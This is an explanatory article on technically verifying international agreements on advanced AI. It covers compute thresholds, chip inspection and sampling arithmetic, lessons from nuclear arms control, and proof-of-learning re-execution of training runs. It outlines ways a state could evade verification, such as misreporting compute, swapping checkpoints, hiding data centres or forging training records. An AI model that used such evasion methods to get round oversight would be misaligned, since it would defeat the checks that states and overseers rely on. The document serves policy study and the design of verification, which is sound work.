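# Technical verification of international agreements on advanced AI

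## What verification of an AI agreement has to establish

Technical verification of an AI agreement is the use of measurements, records and computation to check whether a state keeps a promise about its advanced AI systems. The methods have to work between rivals that will not hand over their models, data and code. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far made promises to each other without verification. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither the dialogue nor the accompanying channel for AI incidents has any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military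 decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included the agreement.

Suppose the two went further and agreed that each would declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and let the other test the resulting model before release. A training run is the long computation that uses data to set a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers carry out training runs on AI chips, processors built for this arithmetic and wired together by the thousand in data centres. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses a figure of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day for one H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia, running at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would need 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and longer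 in practice, because no run keeps every chip fully busy. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point. Afterwards, the same chips can run the finished model to answer questions or write code, which is called inference.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the state that has to show its compliance the Prover and whoever checks it the Verifier, terms taken from computer security. In an AI agreement, each state would be both Prover and Verifier, though an international agency could also do the checking. The Prover submits a declaration, a confidential report of which chips it owns and what it ran on them.

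The Prover could cheat in several ways. It could report a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as one of 9 × 10²⁵. It could submit an early checkpoint for testing and release a later, more capable one. It could skip a required test while otherwise describing the model truthfully. It could claim that it used half a data centre to serve customers during the spring when it was using that half for training. Or it could do the whole run in an undeclared building.

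The Verifier also has information to protect. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for whether a model has knowledge of biological weapons. The questions may contain some of that knowledge, and a Prover that sees them in advance can train its model to pass. The Prover has to consider the risk that the Verifier will copy the model's weights during an inspection.

Shavit treats the Prover as a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rule only if it can still look compliant. Under this assumption, the Verifier only has to make detection likely enough, without making cheating impossible, and a flat refusal to cooperate counts as a sign of guilt. No verification method can stop a state that no longer cares about looking compliant from leaving the agreement.

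Looking at a data centre from outside reveals little about what kind of model is being trained there, because training a useful model and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Cloud companies, which rent out chips, can see somewhat more. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), they can probably tell from data they already hold whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computation the customer used. They mostly cannot check what code and data the customer used without reading the customer's confidential files. Testing the models that a company sells does not help verify the ones it keeps to itself.

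In 2022 Mauricio Baker, later the lead author of the 2025 study, appealed to engineers to close this gap. Baker argued that agreements work only if someone can catch violators and then stop or penalise them, and that governments will accept only verification methods that are affordable and protect commercial, military and personal secrets. Baker knew of no method that met these conditions. The tools Baker wanted included counters for the computations a chip performs, devices on network switches that detect very large training runs, and hardware that stops working unless someone keeps authorising it. Baker also wanted software for auditing models and for finding secret data centres in satellite images, and instruments that locate hidden chips by their heat and electromagnetic emissions. Baker cited an estimate that the equivalent of 8 to 15 people worked full time on technical problems of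 AI governance with large-scale risks in mind.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms, such as computation meters in chips and cryptographic proofs of training, that do not yet exist in a form governments can rely on. Harack is more hopeful about the near term and thinks the protected computing available on current chips is probably good enough for checks on commercial models, though not against a great power determined to break it. Harack expects a more robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

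### Four claims that together imply compliance

Baker and colleagues started from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which asks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. They arrived at four claims that a Verifier of AI rules has to establish:

1. The Prover did the declared work as stated.
2. The declared work meets the rule.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
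4. The Prover has no large group of undeclared chips.

Together these claims rule out a large violation. Any large computation by the Prover must have run on chips that the Verifier knows about, because there are not enough others. It must also appear in the declaration, because those chips did no undeclared work of that size. The declaration describes the work accurately, and the work it describes meets the rule. The argument fails without any one of these claims; for example, even a Verifier with perfect tests learns nothing about a model it was never shown.

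The Verifier will not be completely certain of any claim. Suppose it would detect a false description of declared work 95 percent of the time, a breach in honestly declared work 90 percent, undeclared work on known chips 90 percent, and a hidden data centre 40 percent. A Prover that knows these odds and wants to cheat will build the hidden data centre, so the Verifier will catch it only about 40 percent of the time. Improving detection of hidden data centres to 70 percent would raise this overall rate to 70 percent, but improving detection of false descriptions from 95 to 99 percent would not change it.

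Baker and colleagues note two exceptions to this reasoning. First, a Prover might accept a higher risk of discovery if the safest route costs too much, since building a secret data centre is far more expensive than falsifying a report. Second, it might combine small violations. For example, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on hidden chips and another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared work on known chips would together exceed the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, though neither would alone. To address this, they propose that the Verifier look for both kinds of violation down to half the limit, because at least one of the two parts must exceed that threshold if the total exceeds the limit.

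A second method can strengthen a weak step in verification. If two independent searches each have a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the chance that at least one finds it is 64 percent. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for this reason. The gain depends on the searches being independent, since two that rely on the same electricity records will tend to miss the same data centre.

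The 40 percent figure for hidden data centres is invented, but there is reason to expect weakness there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem differently, into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the agreement, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding the existing chips that are still outside it. This scheme treats all checks on declared work as one task and separates hidden chips by age. The separation is useful because inspectors can watch the few factories that make new chips but have to search for the chips already sold.

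They argue that as the computation needed for a violation falls, this search will be the first to fail, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. A catalogue they cite, by the research group Epoch AI, identified the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better, because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten infer from the same data that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

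### How many checks it takes

No Verifier can re-examine everything a large data centre did in a year, so many methods check a random sample. If a fraction f of the items is false and the Verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of hitting at least one false item is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the items is false, a single random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. When 5 percent of the items are false, 60 checks give the Verifier about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. When 1 percent are false, it needs about 300 checks for the same chance. The total number of items hardly matters if it is large, so 60 checks work about as well on a million records as on ten thousand.

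The formula assumes that the Prover cannot predict which items the Verifier will pick, and that checking a false item always reveals it. If checking reveals it only half the time, the effective f drops from 5 to 2.5 percent, and 60 checks have a 78 percent chance of detecting at least one false item. Random sampling also works badly when the falsification is confined to one place. Baker and colleagues warn of records spliced together from two training runs, which look wrong only at the splice. If that is one segment in 10,000, 60 random checks have a 0.6 percent chance of finding it, and a quick test applied to every segment is the better defence.

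Shavit applied the same reasoning to chips. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and inspectors examine randomly chosen chips for these fingerprints and for signs of tampering. Suppose a Prover owns 100,000 H100s and uses 314 of them for a year to exceed the limit on a run by about 10²⁵ FLOP. In any given month, 95 percent of those 314 chips will store an incriminating fingerprint, so f is about 0.3 percent, and 771 inspections a year give a 90 percent chance of catching the run. If the overrun were only the size of the language model Chinchilla, which took about a seventeenth as much computation, the same chance would require about 13,300 inspections a year.

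Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide that are more powerful than the H100 and catch runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that each inspector checks a thousand chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Covering 20 million chips would take about twice as many inspectors, which would still be a modest agency. However, the estimate includes only chips that the Verifier knows about and that have the logging feature.

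### Why chips, and why only in large numbers

Baker and colleagues compare the ingredients of AI that a Verifier could in principle track by how specialised they are and how much physical space they occupy. High-end AI chips best meet these criteria, because they have comparatively few other uses and a large run needs thousands of them, along with the power and cooling to operate them. Power plants are also hard to conceal, but electricity has many other uses, so accounting for all of it would mean monitoring a great deal of unrelated activity. Algorithms and training data take up very little space. Skilled researchers can move to other work, and other people can learn their skills.

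The supply of such chips is also unusually concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print them, and three companies produce the fast memory that goes with them. With so few producers, inspectors have a realistic chance of counting chips as they leave the factory.

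Counting chips leaves a gap, however, because a better algorithm can reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines a 2025 draft agreement that therefore limits research as well as controlling chips.

Chips also matter for verifying restrictions on research, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists this need among the facts a Verifier could use. Baker and colleagues concede that better chips and algorithms will eventually make any given capability too cheap to control. They think verification cannot enforce a fixed limit forever, but can monitor the most advanced systems so that states understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

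They therefore limit its scope to large-scale use, which they define as the computation that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over multiple months. Three thousand H100s running at full speed for ninety days would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The definition is deliberately loose because chips improve and a slightly smaller cluster can do the same job in slightly more time. It includes chips spread across many sites if one actor controls them.

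A much lower threshold would extend verification into private homes. A hundred high-end gaming cards match about 33 H100s, so under a rule on tens of AI chips, the Verifier would have to check that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming cards. Sampling and measurement errors also hide small violations. States could set the threshold higher, since by early 2025 the developers of the most advanced models were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips.

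Shavit notes that once a forbidden training run has produced a model, anyone who holds the weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Verification limited to large-scale use has to detect the run itself, because it may not detect what a few people later do with the model.

Some rules can be verified by establishing only part of the full set of claims. To enforce a cap on how many chips a state may own, the Verifier has to know that none are hidden, but it can ignore what the declared ones do. The 10²⁶ rule covers only training, so the Verifier would not need to examine customers' conversations if it could establish how much of the chips' work was inference. This approach may not keep working, because developers also use inference to generate training data, and Baker and colleagues expect that generating data this way could make up a growing part of training.

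### What verification leaves open

Verification ends with a finding on whether a state has complied, and enforcement is how other states respond to a violation. They might stop complying themselves, impose sanctions or export controls, or in the extreme case attack the violator's data centres. Similarly, the IAEA reports apparent violations, chiefly to the UN Security Council, and leaves the penalty to states. Some devices would both verify and enforce, such as a chip that blocks any computation the agreement doesn't allow. Baker and colleagues advise caution with these, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

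Verification also cannot show that the rule was a good one. A Verifier may establish beyond doubt that a model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, or that it scored below a set threshold on a test of dangerous knowledge, but the model may still be dangerous, because training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do and current tests of risk have serious limits. Much of the same verification apparatus could be used to check a better rule, which is a reason to build it before anyone has settled on one.

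Verification also has to detect a violation while there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes two years into the pause, it needs only 5.7 months, because both countries have kept adding chips. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the period to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

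The dates matter little because the inputs are illustrative assumptions, but the link between speed and cost applies more generally. Baker and colleagues estimate that most methods can work twice as fast at roughly twice the cost, until political deliberation takes longer than the checking. A pause during which chips keep accumulating would therefore become more expensive to verify the longer it lasted.

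## What nuclear arms control shows about verification

Rival states have checked each other's compliance with more than a dozen nuclear weapons agreements over more than fifty years. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed that history to judge how hard it would be to verify an agreement on AI.

Baker compares three kinds of agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and a handful of regional treaties, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make any, and IAEA inspectors check their civilian nuclear industries. In a series of treaties that began in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their missiles, bombers and warheads and checked each other's compliance. Test bans forbid nuclear explosions, which a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations can detect from shock waves and from radioactive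 particles in the air.

In each group, the strongest system in wide use has no known major failure, but few attempts to cheat have tested these systems. The sensor network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced, but neither superpower appears to have tried the most serious violation of a missile treaty, keeping far more weapons than the limit allows. Earlier and weaker systems missed large violations, and the worst failures were in tracking nuclear material.

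### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because getting them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in building a bomb. A state with nuclear power stations has a legitimate use for equipment that can do this. Its operators can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make weapons material instead, and every reactor produces plutonium as a by-product.

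The state first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. Operators then keep accounts of the material in each area of a facility. The basic document is the Physical Inventory Listing, which gives the type, quantity, form and location of all the material on site (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors compare this list with their own counts and measurements.

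Inspectors choose how to measure nuclear material based on how an operator might steal it. To detect whether a few containers have been emptied, they check many containers roughly by counting cans, tipping them to judge their weight and using radiation detectors. Detecting a small loss from every container requires precise measurement, which inspectors apply to a random sample. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA makes the sample large enough to detect a diversion 90 to 95 percent of the time. It aims to catch any loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of what one bomb requires, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics think that half or even an eighth of a significant quantity might be enough.

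Inspectors visit every month, every three months or once a year, depending on how quickly a state could turn the nuclear material into a weapon, and they add some visits at random times. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. After counting the material in a store, an inspector closes the store with a seal that shows tampering and is hard to counterfeit, and sets up a camera. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows that nobody went in, the earlier count still holds.

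The state also has to hand over the design of each facility. Inspectors compare the floor plan with the building during and after construction, using length measurements, satellite images and sometimes equipment that detects underground rooms. An accurate plan helps them decide where to put their cameras and makes it harder to hide a second exit.

The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and its verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under IAEA safeguards.

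### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb while its declared nuclear material remained accounted for. It ran a secret programme in buildings next to those that IAEA inspectors visited, and the agency learned of it only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement without the IAEA noticing. Inspectors were verifying that countries' declarations were correct, but had almost no means of verifying that they were complete.

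According to the experts Baker cites, the negotiators of around 1970 left this gap because they expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities, and thought most states would be unable to build a whole nuclear fuel cycle of their own. They also regarded wider access for inspectors as politically impossible. The IAEA could formally demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but states considered this appropriate only when the agency already had the credible evidence of a violation that it needed the inspection to obtain.

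A state that adopts the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA drew up in the 1990s, must also report its uranium mines, centrifuge factories, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on its nuclear sites. The protocol also lets inspectors visit these places at 24 hours' notice and ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. They take a sample by wiping a surface with a cloth, which they send to a laboratory. Samples from three suspected sites in Iran contained man-made uranium particles that the government struggled to explain.

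Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or operate a secret fuel-cycle facility while under an Additional Protocol. The protocol may have deterred such attempts, but their absence also means that it is almost untested. The IAEA is often slow to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with protocols in force. It also still depends on others to tell it where to look. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main reason it investigated undeclared sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran.

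A Verifier of an AI agreement that builds an excellent system for declared data centres but leaves hidden ones for later would repeat the design that failed in Iraq.

### Missile inspections and the end of the treaties

The first treaties between the superpowers, in 1972, relied on national technical means, meaning a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. The Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared espionage. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced inspections, and START I and New START extended them to long-range weapons.

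Under these treaties, rivals inspected each other directly, without an international agency. Each side told the other where its missiles and bombers were and updated the list as it moved or destroyed them. Each could then make a fixed number of inspections a year, between 10 and 28 depending on the treaty, and only at declared sites. Both sides relied on satellites and spies to find undeclared sites. Missiles are large and few, so inspectors could do most of their work by counting, measuring lengths and reading serial numbers. At three missile assembly plants, teams of 30 monitors lived nearby and checked every vehicle or crate large enough to hold a banned missile, without entering the plant.

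The known serious breach was of the INF Treaty. Twenty-six years after the treaty came into force, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. Russia had begun developing it about five years earlier. Five years after the accusation, it had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was good enough, since it found the violation before Russia gained much from it.

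Detection did not save the treaty, because Russia kept the missile and the United States withdrew. New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the two governments extended it to February 2026, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in early 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. None of the three treaties with missile inspections is now in force.

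### How much inspection a state can accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states hold back from arms control treaties because inspectors learn more than whether a state complies. Inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. Fear of cheating does not by itself explain why these treaties are rare, because a state can always prove its good faith by letting inspectors in.

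In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it does not, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ. Arming costs k. Success brings a gain G over what the state would receive if the deal collapsed, and S is the total that the two sides save by having a deal. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating only if

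[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance that cheating is revealed, either by succeeding or by being detected, multiplied by the most that the monitor can offer for compliance. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain. Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 20 and k is 1. The monitor then has to detect about 17 percent of attempts in each period if G is 60, and 50 percent if G is 120. The more a successful violation would change the balance of power, the closer the monitoring must be.

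Monitoring must reach some minimum level to work, but it also has a maximum safe level, beyond which the monitoring party would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum, and a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

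Iraq after 1991 shows that the access inspectors need to verify disarmament can be more than a government can safely allow. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons work. The same office guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Shavit's scheme for AI chips also treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, and Iraq's case is a reason to be careful with that inference.

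The INF negotiators reached a compromise between the two levels. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, until American officials realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own plants on those terms. In the second round of talks, they proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

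### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators for a comprehensive test ban reached no such compromise. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious events. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20. In late 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew the offer and said the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

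The Soviet side was more willing to share information when this did not require letting foreigners into the country. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the January 1963 talks mentions that the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations.

A hypothetical example shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose seismographs leave 50 unexplained events a year, and five of them are secret tests. Three randomly chosen inspections would have about a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have about a 55 percent chance. The difference is substantial, but neither figure is obviously the right one. Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. *Towards a Test Ban*, a 1963 article in the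 student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, argued that both governments had tacitly conceded that a few would be enough. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, calls each number a political judgment about how much uncertainty the government should accept.

The 1963 treaty excluded underground tests, which removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests. States could similarly write an AI agreement that limits only what satellites can see and leaves everything else unrestricted.

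### Checking a warhead without seeing it

If states refuse inspections because inspectors might learn more than they need to, one remedy is to build instruments that reveal less. The problem is clearest when verifying that a warhead is real. A warhead's radiation is good evidence of what it is, but a detailed measurement also reveals its design. In New START inspections, the host put a soft cover over the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape, but this could not show that the covered objects were real warheads.

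An information barrier lets an inspector check a warhead without seeing the measurements. The two sides agree on a few properties that a real warhead must have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. They seal a radiation detector and a simple computer inside a box. The computer compares the measurements with the agreed values and turns on a green or red light, which is all the inspector sees. Both sides then have to trust the box. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. One way to reassure them is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which ones to take apart.

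In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test in which the instrument never records the secret. It compares the warhead under inspection with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, for example one that the inspector picked at random from a deployed missile. The steps are as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a total count, say 1,000, that every detector should show at the end.
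2. The host, in private, preloads each detector with the difference between 1,000 and the number of neutrons that a real warhead would let through at that point. If 600 would get through, the host preloads 400.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the one under test.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and adds to the counts.
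5. The inspector reads the totals.

If both warheads are real, every detector shows about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If the second warhead is a fake that lets 700 neutrons through at that point, the detector there shows about 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, so an excess of 100 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The host could try to preload one set of detectors to match the fake, but it does not know which set the inspector will put behind the reference warhead, and the wrong choice would spoil both readings. The trick therefore has a one in two chance of working each time, and about a one in a thousand chance of working ten times in a row.

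The test shows only that two objects match, so it can authenticate a warhead only if the reference warhead is real. For AI, the closest counterpart is the trusted cluster, a small computing facility that Prover and Verifier both secure and use to test secret material.

### Where chips and models differ from bombs

AI chips, like uranium and plutonium, are hard to make and easy to count. They are easier to control in one respect, because far fewer companies make advanced chips than mine and process uranium. However, uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and enrichment releases particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth. Baker knows of no equivalent trace for AI.

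A correct count also proves less for chips than for plutonium. Diverted plutonium is missing from its container, so an accurate inventory is strong evidence of compliance. Chips used overnight for a forbidden training run are back to being ordinary chips in their racks the next morning, and the inventory is still correct. The Verifier therefore has to know what the chips computed, and as Baker acknowledges, nuclear arms control never required inspecting software.

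Model weights are harder to account for than missiles because a state can copy them without being detected. Inspectors who watch a state cut up a missile know that the missile is gone, so a treaty can limit how many missiles the state keeps. If they watch the state delete a model, another copy may survive elsewhere, which would make a limit on the number of models almost impossible to check.

Thresholds for AI also go out of date faster than nuclear ones. The amount of plutonium that a bomb needs has not changed much, although critics say that the IAEA's inspection intervals are out of date because modern centrifuges work faster. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP within three years to cover models of the same ability. An AI agreement would therefore need a quick way to change its limits.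 The IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new instruments, by majority vote, but those that each state had to ratify took years longer and still apply in fewer countries.

The nuclear record on protecting commercial secrets is encouraging up to a point. States let cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs, and the IAEA said in a 1998 report, cited by Baker, that it knew of no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. States with nuclear weapons volunteered their civilian plants for inspection to reassure other states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. But an inspector can account for enriched uranium without learning how the centrifuge works, while confirming how a company trained a model may require access to the code and data that the company most wants to protect.

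*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how differences between technologies affect arms control. In Daley's account of the paper, missile silos are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, while a fermenter in an ordinary factory can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres between these cases because they are easy to spot but can serve both civilian and military work.

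### Whether better verification defeats itself

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on advanced AI, at least for training runs that need thousands of specialised chips. For each of the main obstacles (secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent), Baker identifies a nuclear agreement that dealt with a problem as difficult. For example, the superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear bases, which are arguably more sensitive than those of data centres.

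To estimate the inspection workload, Baker imagined a world with 2.5 billion AI chips and a violation that needs 10,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. On Baker's assumptions, IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items in their annual inventories. If the total is instead the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's catalogue, the same calculation gives only about 4,650 chips a year. Like Shavit's estimate, this calculation leaves out hidden chips and assumes that examining a chip would reveal its part in the violation.

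The optimism depends on two preparations. The first, which follows from that assumption, is for engineers to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them. The second is to set up a limited verification system early, with powers that can grow. All the strongest nuclear systems developed from weaker ones. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors, and early on states would have rejected the short-notice inspections that are now routine.

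Krawec's survey of 24 IAEA tools discusses three in detail and suggests which could be adapted to AI first. Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers and shipping records as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies get a medium rating. Hardware inventories, the counterpart of the Physical Inventory Listing, get a low one, because they require an agency with the power to demand them. The easiest tools to copy are therefore ones that the IAEA uses to supplement its accounts, and copying the accounts themselves would first require a treaty.

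Daley doubts that the obstacles can be overcome one at a time, because progress on one can make another worse. Better analysis software helps a Verifier detect a forbidden training run, but it also extracts more secrets from the data the Prover hands over. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on electricity use and hiring, the same reports might show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power. The Prover also has to consider what future software will find in records the Verifier keeps. If the Prover responds by handing over less, more uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

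Daley's answer is a design rule called "filterability". The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they have no need to know. The Prover should also be able to check what the Verifier collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether this can work for advanced AI against a hostile state.

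Daley's rule and Baker's first preparation require much the same technology, so their positions are closer than they first appear. The nuclear cases partly support both. In Iraq, inspections intrusive enough to reassure Washington would have endangered the regime, much as Daley describes. The INF negotiators avoided this problem by limiting what inspectors could see, and the warhead test would limit it further. But both solutions deal with a single object at a single moment. Data centres would produce records for years, and the risk Daley describes grows as the record gets longer. A Verifier that receives and keeps only a yes or no answer each quarter would give a rival's software much less data to analyse than one that stores hourly logs.

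Daley also says the whole argument holds only if both states want warning of what the other is doing. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity, with each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. A state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has no comparable reason to accept monitoring, even if the instruments reveal only whether it is complying.

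## Re-running parts of a training run to check it

The most direct way to check what a Prover's chips computed is re-execution, in which the Verifier takes a piece of the declared computation, runs it again and compares the results. This tests whether the Prover did the declared work as stated, but it cannot reveal a run that the Prover left out of the declaration.

Training suits re-execution because it consists of many small steps of the same kind. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples from the data and measures the model's error on them, called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

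new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The result of a training step depends only on the batch of data, the settings and the model's state before the step. A Verifier with a checkpoint and the data used after it can therefore start in the middle of a run without repeating the earlier steps.

### What the Prover logs and what the Verifier repeats

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure. They had two commercial problems in mind: settling who owns a stolen model, and checking work that a developer has handed out to other people's computers. The Prover's part is mostly record-keeping. During training it logs

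- the weights, once every k steps
- which data points went into each batch
- a hash of those data points, meaning a short code that changes if anyone alters the data
- the settings, such as the learning rate and the type of model.

The Prover encrypts this record so that only the Verifier can read it, and signs it. The Prover can withhold the training data until the Verifier asks for particular batches. The Verifier can then use the hashes to confirm that the Prover did not invent the data afterwards.

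The Verifier works through the record as follows:

1. It checks where the run began. Training normally starts from random weights, so the Verifier tests whether the first checkpoint has the declared random distribution. If the Prover started from an existing model, it has to supply a record for that model too.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. For each epoch, or full pass through the data, it picks the Q largest of these movements.
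4. It loads the checkpoint before each one, repeats the k steps with the same data and settings, and measures the distance between its own weights and the Prover's next checkpoint.
5. It accepts the record if every distance is within a tolerance δ.

Jia and colleagues chose to re-run the parts of training with the largest weight changes because genuine training tends to change the weights gradually, so a large jump is the most likely sign of fabrication.

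The check on the starting point matters for a limit on computation because, without it, a Prover could train a model in secret and then declare only a short run that began from that model's weights. In experiments with two image classifiers, ResNet-20 failed the test for random weights after an average of seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both were barely better than guessing.

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so the distance between two models can be calculated as in ordinary geometry, by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Jia and colleagues also tried the sum of the absolute differences, the largest absolute difference and the angle between the two lists.

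The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest re-run, which never matches perfectly, but much smaller than the distance between two models that independent developers trained from different random starts. For ResNet-20, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1 percent of that distance. Repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and batches, gave about 96 percent, so an honest copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. The Verifier therefore has to check short segments. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, which developers often do anyway, kept the error well below that of the full run.

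The Verifier re-runs Q segments of k steps each per epoch, or Q × k steps. An epoch in these experiments had 390 steps, so re-running one 39-step segment per epoch would take a tenth of the compute used for training. The Verifier would still see almost all the data over the 200 epochs, because the data was shuffled each epoch and the segment would contain a different tenth each time. If a model went through its data only once, the Verifier would see only a tenth of it on the same schedule.

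### Why a matching record is not enough

A match shows that the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next. The Verifier also needs to know that the Prover could not have produced such a record in some other way.

Jia and colleagues expressed this second requirement in terms of computation, saying that forging a record should take at least as much as training the model. They argued that someone working backwards from only the finished weights has to calculate at least one gradient for every step, and so saves no computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several later papers in which researchers produced accepted records without the claimed training.

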